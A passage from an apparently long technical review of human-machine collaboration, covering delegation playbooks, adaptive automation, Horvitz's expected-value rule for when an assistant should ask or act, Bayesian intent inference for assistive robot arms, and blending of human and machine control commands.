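- The listener pays to receive it and to understand it, including any wait while the speaker finishes.
- Both pay for the rest: starting an exchange, delays, imprecise timing, changing speakers, pointing at or showing things, making mistakes, and repairing them.

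People try to keep the two partners' total effort low, which Clark and Brennan call the principle of *least collaborative effort*. This explains why an imprecise request can be sensible. In one experiment, someone trying to identify an abstract figure called it "the person ice skating that has two arms?" The rising tone invited the partner to object if that wasn't enough. Working out a perfect description alone would have taken longer, and might have been impossible without knowing how the partner saw the figure. Likewise, "the cup" followed by "the blue one?" and "yes" can be less work than a full description.

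The balance between wording a message carefully and correcting it later depends on the medium. In conversation, pauses are disruptive and misunderstandings are easy to fix, so people speak quickly and correct themselves as they go. With email, nobody notices a ten-minute delay, but a misunderstanding may take another round of messages to fix, so writers revise before they send. The user sitting beside the arm can make corrections along the way, as in conversation. Someone who leaves an instruction for an inbox agent and goes out for the afternoon should take more care over it, because a question from the agent may sit unanswered until evening.

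Clark and Brennan were writing about people, so their assumption about effort needs adjusting for machines. Software can compose a long backbrief with almost no effort, but the person still has to read it, so nearly all the effort worth minimising is the person's. It is better for the assistant to restate the two or three assumptions most likely to be wrong than to restate them all.

### Calling a play

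In *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation*, Miller and Parasuraman describe a *delegation interface*, or "playbook", that lets a supervisor direct uncrewed aircraft much as a coach calls plays. A coach can direct a whole team with a couple of words because the players have already learned what each play involves. The interface similarly depends on a task model that the supervisor and the automation share. The model is a hierarchy in which each task breaks down into smaller ones, and the supervisor can give an order at any level.

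Miller, in *Delegation Architectures*, walks through one prototype, using a mission to deny the enemy the use of an airfield:

1. The operator chooses one of three plays, in this case "airfield denial".
2. The task model already specifies that this play consists of an approach, an attack and a return, possibly with an attack on air defences as well. The operator doesn't have to spell that out.
3. On a map, the operator marks the four things that the play cannot do without: a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point.
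4. The operator picks the aircraft or leaves the choice to the planning software.
5. The operator can now press "Finish Plan", or open any part of the play and settle more of it. For example, the aircraft can approach in formation or dispersed. The choices go down to the simplest behaviours that the aircraft can carry out by themselves.
6. The planning software fills in whatever the operator left open and checks that the plan is feasible. If the target is too far away for the available fuel, the software reports the problem.
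7. The finished plan goes to the control software, which can make small adjustments during the flight.

An operator can make a workable plan for several aircraft with as few as five selections, or specify much more of the plan when the mission is delicate.

Miller distinguishes five kinds of instruction that a full system should accept. The supervisor can state a goal, lay down a plan, list things to avoid, list things to include, or set a policy for judging outcomes. A subordinate given a goal should reach it by any available means or report that it can't, while one given a plan should follow it regardless of the outcome. A machine that confuses the two will either stick to a pointless plan or improvise when the user wanted the plan followed.

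The airfield prototype accepted only plans and things to include. A separate prototype handled policy, using rules in which a commander assigned an importance to each kind of request for space on a battlefield network. Weather information might get 0.2 in general, but 0.8 when requested for a reconnaissance task, from a particular satellite and for a particular division. The software compared each request with the rules, usually starting from the most specific, and applied the first one that fitted. These rules come close to Winner and colleagues' statement of values, in a form that a computer can apply, but they can miss much of what the commander values. In Miller's illustration, any request that the commander failed to foresee falls under a catch-all rule worth 0.1, however urgent it is.

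Planning a mission in advance is supervisory control. The same method suits shared control if the person can call a play while both partners are already working, as when the user steers the arm to a jug and then says "pour".

Miller acknowledged that the prototypes were proofs of concept that nobody had yet tested rigorously with users, and that delegating can create more work than it saves, as it can with a badly trained subordinate. In the same year, Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues (2005), in *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision*, reported better performance from such an interface when people supervised several robots in a game called RoboFlag. This answers the worry for that game, but the saving depends on how well the plays fit the work, so it has to be shown again for each new task.

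### Who decides when the automation steps in

A playbook is a form of *adaptable* automation, in which the machine takes on a task when the user tells it to. *Adaptive* automation monitors the surroundings or the user for a trigger, such as an emergency or signs of overload, and changes what it does in response. Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes (2012) note that adaptive systems often do this without explicit instruction from the user. Designers disagree about whether the machine should wait for a request or act when it infers that the user would welcome its help.

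Miller and Parasuraman argue that the assistant should wait to be given a task. They hold that delegation between people avoids many of the problems of adaptive automation, and that people who delegate to machines in the same way can gain a better grasp of the situation, a more balanced workload and better overall performance. Users who hand over a task know they have done so, so they can't be surprised by a trigger they didn't know about, and they remain clearly in charge. The RoboFlag result supports this view.

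The case for adaptive automation is that people need help most when they have the least attention to spare for requesting it. A pilot with an engine on fire may be too busy to choose a play. Sometimes there is no time for a request. Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017), in *Humans and Autonomy*, note that a machine may have to avoid a collision before anyone could grant permission. Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, pooled studies from 2000 to 2025 and found that adaptive automation reliably reduced workload, with moderate gains in performance and safety.

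A lower workload shows that adaptive help is useful, but adaptable automation might have lowered it as much. To settle the dispute, an experiment would have to give people both kinds of automation on the same task, and include times when they are too busy to ask for help and times when the adaptive trigger fires by mistake.

The findings do narrow down when each side is right. In Johnson's analysis, trust developed better when the person's state or an outside event triggered the change, and when the person could see the change and quickly override it. When the machine switched in response to performance, and did so without making the change clear or at a bad moment, people lost trust, focused too narrowly or had trouble keeping up their skills.

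Giving users more choice does not always help either. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues let operators choose how much information they received about the automation. Operators used the automation more accurately when they had more of this information, but choosing the level themselves gave them no advantage over a fixed setting. Although the study concerned what a system displays, not which tasks it takes on, it is still evidence against the idea that control over settings is a benefit in itself.

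Some systems combine the two. Barnes and colleagues describe adaptive systems in which the operator agrees before the mission who will have precedence in which circumstances. In one arrangement for missile defence, the operator can override the system until a critical deadline, after which the system engages the incoming missile automatically. The person has stated the intent in advance, so the machine only has to detect that the condition holds. A wheelchair user could do the same by telling the chair to slow down near stairs. This seems the best arrangement wherever people can foresee the circumstances, and the machine may still be able to ask when they can't.

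### When the machine should ask

A helper who asks about everything is not much help. Barnes, Lakhmani and colleagues (2019), in *Issues in Human‒Agent Communication*, use the order "put a glass of water down" as an example. A person would look for a table rather than drop the glass or leave it on the floor, and would ask only if there was no obvious place for it.

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) offers a way to calculate when a user's goal is obvious enough for an assistant to act without asking. It describes LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's email program Outlook. When the user opened a message, LookOut used a text classifier to estimate the probability that the user would want to consult the calendar or schedule a meeting. The classifier had learned from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. Depending on the probability, LookOut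 did nothing, asked the user, or drafted the appointment.

The rule is to choose the option with the highest expected value. Let *p* be the probability that the person wants the help. Suppose that acting is worth 1 if the person wants it and −1 if not. Asking is worth less than acting when the help is welcome, say 0.6, because the person has to answer first. An unwanted question is a small nuisance, worth −0.2. Doing nothing counts as 0 either way. Weighting each value by its probability gives the last column:

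| | Help wanted | Help not wanted | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Act** | 1 | −1 | *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 |
| **Ask** | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.6*p* − 0.2(1 − *p*) = 0.8*p* − 0.2 |
| **Do nothing** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Asking beats doing nothing when 0.8*p* − 0.2 > 0, which means *p* is above 0.25. Acting beats asking when 2*p* − 1 > 0.8*p* − 0.2, which means *p* is above two-thirds. So the machine should do nothing when *p* is below 0.25, ask when it is between 0.25 and two-thirds, and act when it is higher.

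The thresholds move with the stakes. If a wrong action costs *L* instead of 1, acting becomes better than asking only when *p* exceeds (*L* − 0.2)/(*L* + 0.2). Here is what happens when one value changes and the others stay as they were:

| Change | Ask above | Act above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| A wrong action costs 5, as when hot tea lands on the user | 0.25 | 0.92 |
| Failing to give wanted help costs 0.5, because the user is in a hurry | 0.15 | 0.67 |
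| An unwanted question costs 0.6, because the user is concentrating | never | 0.50 |

The second row shows why an inbox agent might file a newsletter without asking but should check before it sends a reply, even if it is equally sure of both. The last row shows, less intuitively, that when questions are disruptive enough, the machine should stop asking and act on anything more likely than not. That is reasonable only because the penalty for a wrong action is still at most 1. If the penalties for asking and for acting wrongly both rise, the machine should mostly leave the person alone.

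Horvitz also notes that an unwanted appointment window does more harm when the user is deep in another task, and less on a large screen where it covers nothing important. Horvitz measured how long users spent on a message before they turned to the calendar. The time rose with the length of the message and then levelled off, so LookOut waited longer after a long message before making an offer. The paper does not compare people who worked with LookOut to people who worked without it, so the case for the calculation rests on its logic and on whether the designer has chosen sensible values.

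LookOut could also do only part of a task, an option the table leaves out. If it could not identify a specific day and time in a message, it opened the calendar at the relevant week and left the rest to the user. A robot arm can similarly move to a point from which it could reach either the tissue or the cup.

The choice between the tissue and the cup also differs from LookOut's problem in that the user certainly wants one of the two. Asking "Tissue or cup?" is therefore useful whatever the answer, and is worth 0.6 in both cases. Acting on the more likely goal is still worth 2*p* − 1, where *p* is now the probability of that goal, so the arm should ask while *p* is below 0.8. After the user's push toward the tissue, *p* was exactly 0.8, which made asking and acting equally good. Waiting is a better option here than in the inbox, because the user's next push on the joystick will provide more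 evidence without a question.

### Noticing that something is missing

LookOut only had to estimate one probability. A language-model assistant takes requests about almost anything, so it first has to detect that a request is incomplete and then work out which question would get the missing information.

Li, Kim and Wang (2025), in *QuestBench*, tested the second of these skills. They took problems in logic, planning and school mathematics, each missing one fact needed to solve it, and had models pick the right question from a list. Leading models at the time did well on the mathematics but chose correctly on only 40 to 50 percent of the logic and planning problems. The models had this difficulty even with problems they could solve when no fact was missing.

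Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering*, studied both skills together by giving coding agents vague descriptions of software problems and a simulated user who could supply the missing details. The agents were poor at telling vague descriptions from complete ones, but when they asked the user questions, the answers helped them considerably.

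Models have become much better at logic, planning and programming since then, so the scores are probably out of date. The finding that solving a problem and noticing what is missing from it are different skills may well last. Neither experiment measured how much the questions would bother a real person, which is needed to judge whether a model asks too few or too many.

Horvitz's calculation also depends on people thinking before they answer. After the fortieth request for confirmation in a day, many will click "yes" without reading. An unwanted action then goes ahead, and the person has also been bothered with a question, so asking is worth −1.2 instead of −0.2 when the help is not wanted. Asking is then worse than simply acting, however likely the person is to want the help. An inbox agent that seeks approval for each newsletter can archive the wrong ones as often as an agent that never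 asks, and take up the user's time too.

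## Inferring a person's goal from what they do

If an assistant asks too many questions, people start clicking through them without thinking, so for most of a task it has to rely on what the person does. The user of the robot arm pushes the joystick to move the arm, but each push is also a clue to where the arm should end up. Intent inference means estimating a person's goal from clues like these, which the person didn't intend as messages.

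### From scripts to planners

Early cockpit software looked for the pilot's goal in a library of known procedures, an approach that computer scientists call *plan recognition*. Norman Geddes described one such design in *Intent Inferencing Using Scripts and Plans* (1985). A script is a standard sequence of steps, such as the routine for landing, while a plan leaves the order of the steps open. The software first checks whether each new action fits a script already under way. If it doesn't, the software looks for a plan that could contain the action, and then for a goal that the plan could serve. An action that fits nothing is either a mistake or part of something the designers left out. The Pilot's Associate programmes later built on this approach.

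A library suits a cockpit because manuals already prescribe most of the procedures. No manual prescribes how to reach a tissue, and the gripper could take countless paths to it. Miquel Ramírez and Hector Geffner, in *Plan Recognition as Planning* (2009), replaced the library with a planner, which is software that finds the most efficient way to reach a given goal. For each possible goal, the planner works out the most efficient route overall and the most efficient route that includes what the person has already done. The difference between the two is the detour the person would have made if that were the goal.

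Suppose the tissue and the cup are each 50 centimetres from the gripper and 60 centimetres from each other. The user moves the gripper 20 centimetres straight towards the tissue. This is the direct route to the tissue, but a user who wants the cup would still have about 48 centimetres to go, making the whole trip about 68 centimetres, 18 more than the direct route. People seldom go that far out of their way, so the tissue is the better guess.

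If someone puts a book on the table, the planner needs only its position, whereas a library would need a new entry. But the planner also needs the right cost function. A user who steers wide to keep water away from the laptop seems to be making a detour unless that function includes the laptop.

### Updating the belief

Ramírez and Geffner turned the detours into probabilities in a follow-up paper in 2010. Most assistive arms use the same principle in a form that updates with every input. Hoffman, Bhattacharjee and Nikolaidis (2023), in *Inferring Human Intent and Predicting Human Action in Human–Robot Collaboration*, list many systems that rely on Bayes' rule:

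*b*′(*g*) = *P*(*h* | *s*, *g*) × *b*(*g*) ÷ Σ [*P*(*h* | *s*, *g*′) × *b*(*g*′)]

- *b*(*g*) is the belief in goal *g* before the new input, and *b*′(*g*) is the belief after it.
- *P*(*h* | *s*, *g*), the *likelihood*, is the probability that the person would give input *h* in state *s* if the goal were *g*.
- The sum runs over every goal *g*′ in the goal set and makes the new probabilities add up to one.

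The likelihood is the hard part, because it takes a model of how people with a given goal behave. The usual choice is the *noisily rational* model, in which people tend towards the best action but sometimes miss it, and better actions are exponentially more likely:

*P*(*h* | *s*, *g*) = exp(*β* × *Q*(*s*, *h*, *g*)) ÷ Σ exp(*β* × *Q*(*s*, *h*′, *g*))

- *Q*(*s*, *h*, *g*) is the value of input *h* for someone in state *s* who wants *g*. It might measure how much of the remaining distance the input saves.
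- *β* measures how consistently the person picks good inputs. At zero the person pushes at random, and at very high values the person always makes the best push.
- exp is the exponential function. It makes each extra unit of value multiply the chance of an input, relative to the others, by the same factor.
- The sum runs over every input *h*′ that the person could have given.

For example, suppose the joystick allows only two pushes, left towards the tissue and right towards the cup. A push towards the user's goal has a value of 1, a push away from it has a value of 0, and *β* is 0.405. Since exp(0.405) is 1.5 and exp(0) is 1, a user who wants the tissue pushes left with probability 1.5 ÷ 2.5 = 0.6, and one who wants the cup pushes left with probability 0.4. Each push to the left is therefore 1.5 times as likely from a user who wants the tissue as from one who wants the cup.

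If the two goals start out equally likely, each push to the left multiplies the odds that the tissue is the goal by 1.5. Over five pushes, the probability rises to 60, 69, 77, 84 and 88 percent. The last figure comes from odds of 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1. A push to the right would cancel one push to the left. In the earlier calculation, asking was the arm's best choice while the likelier goal had a probability below 80 percent, so here it could start to act after the fourth push.

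Suppose the user has a tremor, and the true *β* is half of what the machine assumes. Halving *β* takes the square root of the odds, so the same five pushes justify only 2.8 to 1, or 73 percent. The arm acts as if it had a 12 percent chance of being wrong when the real chance is 27 percent, and by the earlier rule it should still be asking the user. The user would have to make ten such pushes to justify 88 percent. If the machine instead assumes the user is noisier than they really are, the arm is slow to help. That mistake is usually less harmful, though help is of little use once the gripper is already at the tissue.

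The noisily rational model also treats mistakes as random, so that they cancel out over time. But a person who has misremembered which way the stick works makes the same mistake every time, and each push raises the probability the machine assigns to the wrong goal. Hoffman and colleagues describe a related problem that Jonnavittula and Losey tackled, in which a machine overestimates what a person with a disability can do with the controls and so may mistake a clumsy path for the one the person prefers. To avoid this, the machine has to compare the path with the paths that this person could have produced.

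Some systems train a neural network to map signals directly to goals, without an explicit model. Hoffman and colleagues consider such networks more accurate than Bayesian methods in their basic forms. But the networks need a lot of data, which is hard to collect about people working with robots. They are also hard to inspect, whereas a designer who suspects the Bayesian arm is overconfident can check its *β*.

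### Which signals to use

Argall, in *Information Extraction Under Communication Constraints with Assistive Robots*, argues for first determining how much the ordinary control signals can reveal. Users already have the joystick or switch, know how to use it, and don't have to take their attention off the task to supply extra information. But control signals reveal little until the paths to the objects diverge.

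Gaze can reveal a goal sooner, because people usually look at things before they reach for them. For *Using gaze patterns to predict task intent in collaboration* (2015), Huang, Andrist and colleagues recorded pairs of people in which one asked the other for sandwich ingredients. Their software correctly predicted the ingredient from gaze alone 76 percent of the time, about 1.8 seconds before the spoken request. But the user of the arm will often look at things other than the goal, such as the gripper, to see where it is, or a visitor who has just come in.

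For people who can move their arms, the body is another source of evidence about their goal. Hoffman and colleagues describe a network by Choi and colleagues that takes a person's arm pose and the point where their gaze meets the table, and produces a map of where they are likely to put an object down. The robot commits only when the likely area on the map is small enough. When the person and robot hold the same object, the force the person applies can also indicate their goal, as in a system by Haninger and colleagues that kept a separate model of the expected force for each goal.

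Muscles and the brain provide signals even when a person can barely move. Electrodes on the skin pick up a muscle's electrical activity slightly before the muscle produces force, and many powered prostheses use this activity as their control input. The signal drifts as the skin sweats or the muscle tires. Electrodes in or on the head can record brain activity directly. Downey and colleagues (2016) combined signals from implants in the motor cortex with a camera system that recognised objects, and two people with paralysis grasped things more reliably than with the brain signals alone. In both cases the machine decodes the movement the person is attempting, but it still has to infer its purpose.

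Context can enter the calculation as the starting belief. If the user nearly always has tea at this hour, the arm might start with odds of 4 to 1 for the cup. Five pushes towards the tissue would bring the odds to only 1.9 to 1 for the tissue, a probability of 66 percent. This starting belief makes the arm better on ordinary days but slower when the user spills something and needs a tissue quickly.

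A machine can combine signals by multiplying their likelihoods if the signals are independent given the goal. A glance and a push often aren't, because users look where they are about to steer, so the machine counts the same evidence twice.

### What a limited interface adds

The people who most need an assistive arm often have the most limited controls. A sip-and-puff device, for example, may register only hard and soft sips and puffs, so the user has to switch between *control modes* that each move the robot along only one or two of its axes.

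Gopinath (2022), in *Active Intent Disambiguation, Control Interpretation, and Arbitration for Assistive Robotics*, models what happens between the wish and the signal. The user wants a certain movement or mode switch, *c*. The user then means to make some physical action on the interface, *i*, and may choose the wrong one through misremembering the controls. Finally, the interface measures an action, *m*, which may differ from *i* because a soft puff came out hard. The likelihood adds up all the ways in which the measured signal could have come about:

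*P*(*m* | *s*, *g*) = Σ Σ *P*(*m* | *i*) × *P*(*i* | *c*) × *P*(*c* | *s*, *g*)

The two sums run over every possible *c* and *i*. The last factor can be the noisily rational model or something similar, and the other two describe the person's memory and breath control. If the interface in the two-push example registers one push in five as its opposite, a registered push to the left is only 1.27 times as likely under "tissue", and five of them raise the probability of "tissue" to 77 percent instead of 88.

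Gopinath and Mahdieh Nejati Javaremi tested the idea with ten people who steered a simulated robot along a marked path with a sip-and-puff device. They first measured how well each person remembered the controls and how often they made errors with each kind of breath. In the main test, the software either did nothing, blocked inputs it judged to be mistakes, or replaced them with the input it judged the person had meant. With replacement, almost everyone completed every trial. Without help, people switched modes up to three times as often as they needed to. Blocking made people slower than no help, because two wrong mode switches would sometimes have brought them to the right mode.

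The marked path made the test easier than real use because there was only one best move at each point, so any other move was probably a slip. When the goal is unknown, an unexpected puff may be a slip on the way to the tissue or a correct move towards the cup, and the machine has to judge which is more likely.

An interface also affects how people move even when they make no mistakes. Some people with severe impairments can drive a wheelchair forward or turn it, but cannot do both at once. Argall proposes giving the planner the same restrictions and then comparing the user's signals with the routes still possible. Otherwise, a user who drives straight ahead before turning towards a door will seem to want something on the far wall.

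### Widening the goal set

In all these methods the machine starts with a goal set, and someone usually has to write it. Liu, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *CASPER*, handed this job to a vision-language model, an AI model that takes both images and text. Their system, Casper, helps a person drive a wheeled robot with two arms, in four steps:

1. The model looks at the camera image and lists what the user might plausibly want, as pairs of a skill and an object, such as "pick up" and "the pasta jar". The robot has eight skills, which include pouring, pressing a button and opening a door with a key card. The model leaves out pairs that make no sense, such as putting something down when the gripper is empty.
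2. While the user steers, the model looks at a series of recent images, with the gripper highlighted and an arrow to show its movement, and picks the likeliest pair from the list.
3. The software puts the same question to the model several times in parallel. If too few of the answers agree, the robot stays silent and the user carries on.
4. If enough agree, the robot proposes the action aloud. The user presses one key to accept or another to refuse. After an acceptance, the robot performs the action alone and hands control back.

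The last step makes Casper partly a traded-control system, since the user gives up control while the robot works. But Casper infers the goal while the user is still steering, and it can use general knowledge that a calculation of distances leaves out. In one test, the gripper held a jar of pasta and passed close to a box of sweetener on its way to a pan. Older methods predicted that the user wanted to pour the pasta into the sweetener, while Casper predicted the pan.

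Thirteen people used Casper and three alternatives for tasks with several steps, such as fetching a toy and taking it through a door to another table. The alternatives were manual control, HAT, which chose the object nearest the robot's hand, and RBII, which applied Bayes' rule to the recent movement.

| Method | Tasks completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Casper | 89% | 219 s |
| Manual control | 76% | 256 s |
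| RBII | 45% | 253 s |
| HAT | 40% | 248 s |

The two older methods did much worse than no help at all, even though Liu and colleagues gave them Casper's prediction of the skill, so they only had to choose the object. But both methods were designed for grasping, and these tasks involved pouring and doors. The low scores are therefore better evidence of how much wrong guesses hurt performance than of how well Bayesian inference can work with a suitable model of the task.

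Participants reported less workload with Casper than with manual control on every scale except the rating of their own performance. Some found Casper slow. One said that it sometimes inferred the goal correctly but failed to carry out the action, leaving the robot in a position that was harder to control. Casper ran on GPT-4o, which current models far surpass, so the inference would probably be better now, though a better model wouldn't by itself fix a clumsy grasp.

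All thirteen participants were able-bodied and steered with a 3D mouse, which gives far richer signals than a sip-and-puff device. Casper's goals also don't include how to do a task, such as which path to take with a full cup. Agreement between repeated answers is a rougher measure of confidence than a probability. Checking for agreement reduced wrong predictions, but repeated answers from one model can all contain the same error, such as naming the wrong pan.

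Another way to avoid a fixed list of goals is to predict only where the person wants to go next. In *A Shared Control Framework for Mobile Robots with Planning-Level Intention Prediction*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) represent the intended movement over the next short stretch as a cone-shaped region in front of the robot, and replan the robot's path through that region. This suits a search-and-rescue robot whose operator spots victims along the way, because their positions can't be listed beforehand. In a study with ten people, operators spent 60 percent less time steering than under direct control, and 10 percent less than with a simpler form of shared control. Predicting a region is enough when a robot only has to drive somewhere, but a robot arm can't shape its grip until the system has identified which object it is reaching for.

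### Getting the goal to show sooner

Besides interpreting the inputs it gets, the machine can arrange to get more informative ones, which Gopinath calls *intent disambiguation*. If the tissue and the cup are at the same height, pushing in the up-and-down mode won't reveal which one the user wants, but a single push in the left-and-right mode would help.

The exact measure of how telling the next input should be is its *mutual information* with the goal:

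*I*(*s*) = Σ *b*(*g*) Σ *P*(*h* | *s*, *g*) × log₂[*P*(*h* | *s*, *g*) ÷ *P*(*h* | *s*)]

The first sum runs over goals and the second over inputs, and *P*(*h* | *s*) is the probability of the input averaged over all goals. If the user would do the same thing whatever the goal, the logarithm is zero and so is the information. Settling a choice between two equally likely goals takes 1 bit. A push with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, as in the worked example, provides only 0.03 bits on average. If the gripper's position makes the probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, a push provides 0.53 bits on average. A single push to the left would then raise the belief to 90 percent, which is higher than it was after all five pushes in the example.

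Gopinath and Argall first tried a simpler score that ranked only the control modes. Eight people used a real robot arm to reach for objects and to pour from a cup. They could press a button to have the machine select the mode in which their next movement should reveal the most about their goal. This feature significantly reduced the total number of button presses when people used switches in a headrest, but with a joystick, the presses used to request a mode offset the presses saved. People were no faster with either device, and they completed 92.5 percent of trials with the feature, compared with 97.9 percent without it. The participants overwhelmingly preferred to have it, but they sometimes requested a mode and then immediately switched out of it. They knew from their training that the chosen mode was meant to help the robot identify their goal, but Gopinath suggests that they may not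 have understood how their movements would do that.

In a later experiment with nine people, Gopinath used mutual information and let the machine decide when it needed a more revealing input. Person and machine took turns steering a simulated robot. When the machine was unsure of the goal on its turn, it moved the robot a short way, changed the mode, or did both, so that the person's next input would reveal more. The machine then helped earlier, and people needed fewer mode switches, fewer turns and less time.

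Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, extend the idea to longer tasks. They look for *critical decision points*, where people with different goals would act differently next. Their robot looks four moves ahead and favours actions that both lead the person to such a point and help with many of the possible goals.

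Suppose a person in a kitchen is making either oatmeal or a parfait, and the robot can't tell which. It fetches a spoon, which both dishes need. Once the shared steps are done, the person has to fetch either salt for the oatmeal or sugar for the parfait. In simulations with 30 recipes, which took 18.7 steps on average, a robot using this strategy and its partner needed 0.7 extra steps. A robot that always chose the most informative action caused 7 extra steps because it committed too early to unwanted ingredients. A robot that updated its belief about the goal without seeking out decision points caused 11.

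The partner in those simulations was a program that followed the recipes, and one of the researchers played the person in two trials with a real robot. Ghose and colleagues also assume strict turns, in which nobody may wait or repeat a step. Their results depend heavily on that rule, but a real cook who has run out of shared steps can wait to see what the robot does.

The same method works against people who want to hide their goals. In a game of hide-and-seek, the robot showed itself to make the hider dodge towards a junction, then moved out of view and watched which way the hider went. When a researcher controlled the hider, the robot caught it in 27 time steps, while two simpler strategies took 24 and 39 steps longer. An assistant has less justification than a robot playing against an opponent for steering people without telling them.

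### Changes of mind and repeated evidence

Even when the machine acts to get better evidence, the update has to interpret that evidence correctly. The update's best-known weakness is that the person's goal may be missing from the goal set. The basic update also assumes that the goal stays the same and that each input is new evidence.

Suppose the user has made twenty pushes towards the tissue, which puts the odds above 3,000 to 1, and then decides to have some tea first. If the machine assumes the goal is fixed, it takes twenty pushes towards the cup to get back to even odds. Gopinath's general formula includes a probability that the goal has changed since the last input, although Gopinath then simplifies it by assuming that the goal is fixed. If the machine allows a 5 percent chance of a switch before each push, the probability it gives the tissue never rises above 91 percent, and four pushes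 towards the cup are enough to make the cup more likely. However, the machine is then less confident when the user's goal stays the same, and five pushes to the left give 83 percent instead of 88.

The assumption that inputs are independent fails more often. Software reads a joystick many times a second, so one push, held for a moment, can produce five readings. If the user made only one decision, the odds should be 1.5 to 1, which corresponds to a belief of 60 percent. A designer can correct for the repetition by counting only changes in the input or by lowering *β*.

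People also react to the machine. Suppose the arm drifts left towards the tissue, and a user who wants the tissue thinks it is drifting too far and nudges it back to the right. In the update, that nudge raises the estimated probability that the user wants the cup. To interpret it correctly, the likelihood has to include the machine's own action, as *P*(*h* | *s*, *a*, *g*). That takes a model of how people correct a moving arm, which is harder to build than a model of how they steer a still one. Hoffman and colleagues argue more generally that a method that ignores the robot's effect on people is unlikely to work once they adapt to it.

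Methods that treat closeness to an object as evidence of the user's goal can reinforce a wrong guess without any further input from the user. If the machine wrongly guesses that the user wants the tissue, it moves the gripper towards it. Because the gripper is now closer, the estimated probability that the tissue is the goal rises, which seems to justify more help. It is safer to update the estimate only on what the user does with the controls.

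A user who is not moving the joystick is as hard to interpret as the inactive pilot in Billings's example. Gopinath proposes one rule that lets the system's belief about the goal drift back towards equal probabilities while there is no input. This protects a user who has stopped to think, but a user who has let go because the arm is doing the right thing may lose the arm's help halfway to the tissue.

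## Dividing control while the goal is uncertain

The arm has to move before the machine is sure of the goal. At a probability of 0.8 for the tissue, asking and acting came out equal in the earlier calculation, but there acting meant taking over the whole movement. In shared control the machine can also do part of the work, which raises the question of how much each partner's input should count while the goal is uncertain.

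### A weighted average

The simplest answer is *linear blending*, which averages the two commands. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, treat it as a common description of many earlier systems:

executed command = (1 − *α*) × *h* + *α* × *a*

Here *α* is the machine's share of control, from 0 (the person steers unaided) to 1 (the machine does everything). In a system that takes over near the object, *α* jumps to 1 there. A system that intervenes less keeps *α* below some ceiling. Dragan and Srinivasa propose that *α* depend on how good the machine's prediction is.

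Take the same table as before, with the tissue 40 centimetres ahead of the gripper and 30 to the left, and the cup 40 ahead and 30 to the right. The user's push asks for 10 centimetres per second forward and 2 to the left. The direct route to the tissue, at the machine's speed of 10 centimetres per second, is 8 forward and 6 to the left. One simple measure of confidence is the gap between the two probabilities, 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If *α* equals that gap, the motors receive:

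- forward: 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 8 = 8.8
- left: 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 6 = 4.4

The gripper turns towards the tissue more sharply than the user steered, which is welcome four times out of five. The fifth time, the user wants the cup and pushes 2 to the right, but the arm still moves left at 2.8. The user would have to push 9 to the right just to stop it. Pushing right also lowers the belief that the user wants the tissue, and *α* with it, but until that happens the user has to push against the arm's motion. Capping *α* at 0.3 would reduce the push needed to stop the arm to 2.6, but it would also halve the machine's share of control when the estimate is right.

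### Timid and aggressive help

In a short 2012 report, *Assistive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks*, Dragan and Srinivasa tested this trade-off with eight students. Each student steered a robot called HERB towards the farther of two objects on a table using arm movements tracked by a camera system. The robot's assistance headed for the correct object in half the tasks. In the rest, it headed for whichever object was closest to the user's current position, which at first was the wrong one. A timid mode gave more help as confidence rose, up to a ceiling, and never took control away, while an aggressive mode took control as soon as confidence passed a minimum.

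| | Prediction right | Prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy grasp** | About equally fast; preferences split | Timid help faster and preferred |
| **Hard grasp** | Aggressive help faster for every participant, and preferred | Timid help faster and preferred |

The average task took about 28 seconds, and a wrong prediction added 30 seconds. Aggressive help was 19 seconds slower overall, but that figure depends on the experimenters' choice to make half the predictions wrong. If a takeover saved 10 seconds when the prediction was right and added 30 when it was wrong, it would save time on average only if more than three-quarters of the predictions were right.

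The robot's confidence also rose with closeness to the predicted object. Since the wrong predictions were always for the closest object, the robot was often confident when it was wrong. This is the worst case for any rule that gives the machine more control when it is more confident. A better measure of confidence might have made aggressive help look less bad.

Earlier experiments had disagreed about whether people like assertive help. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Assistive Teleoperation*, think task difficulty explains this. People accept a takeover when manual control is very hard, but on easy tasks some would rather stay in charge than save a few seconds. Trust mattered too, since participants who had seen the robot guess wrong said they no longer trusted the aggressive mode, and they could not tell from the robot's motion whether its current guess was right.

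### When two safe movements average to a collision

Suppose a jug stands directly in front of the gripper. The user steers left around it, while the machine's planner steers right. Either route is safe, but averaging the two commands with equal weights cancels their leftward and rightward parts and sends the gripper straight into the jug.

Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, attributes the defect to the order of the steps. The machine first picks its single best route without regard to the person, and only then blends it with the person's input. If the person has picked another good route, the machine can't help with it. Trautman also proves that blending is in general not the best choice when safety, efficiency and agreement with the person all count.

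The proposed remedy keeps several possible routes for each partner, with a probability for each, and picks the most probable combination. Combinations in which the partners diverge get low scores. Suppose the machine's planner gives the right-hand route a probability of 0.55 and the left-hand one 0.45, and the probability that the user is going left is 0.9. Left for both scores 0.9 × 0.45, or about 0.41, while right for both scores 0.1 × 0.55, or about 0.06. The arm therefore goes left, although the planner alone would have narrowly favored going right.

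Trautman (2016), in *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control*, argues that no other approach could do better than generalized shared control. That holds only if the probabilities are right, and Trautman acknowledges that nobody knows the full joint distribution in advance, so a designer has to approximate it. The paper compares the approach with blending through thought experiments. Its one experimental result, a threefold gain in safety and efficiency, came from a related method for robots crossing crowds without an operator.

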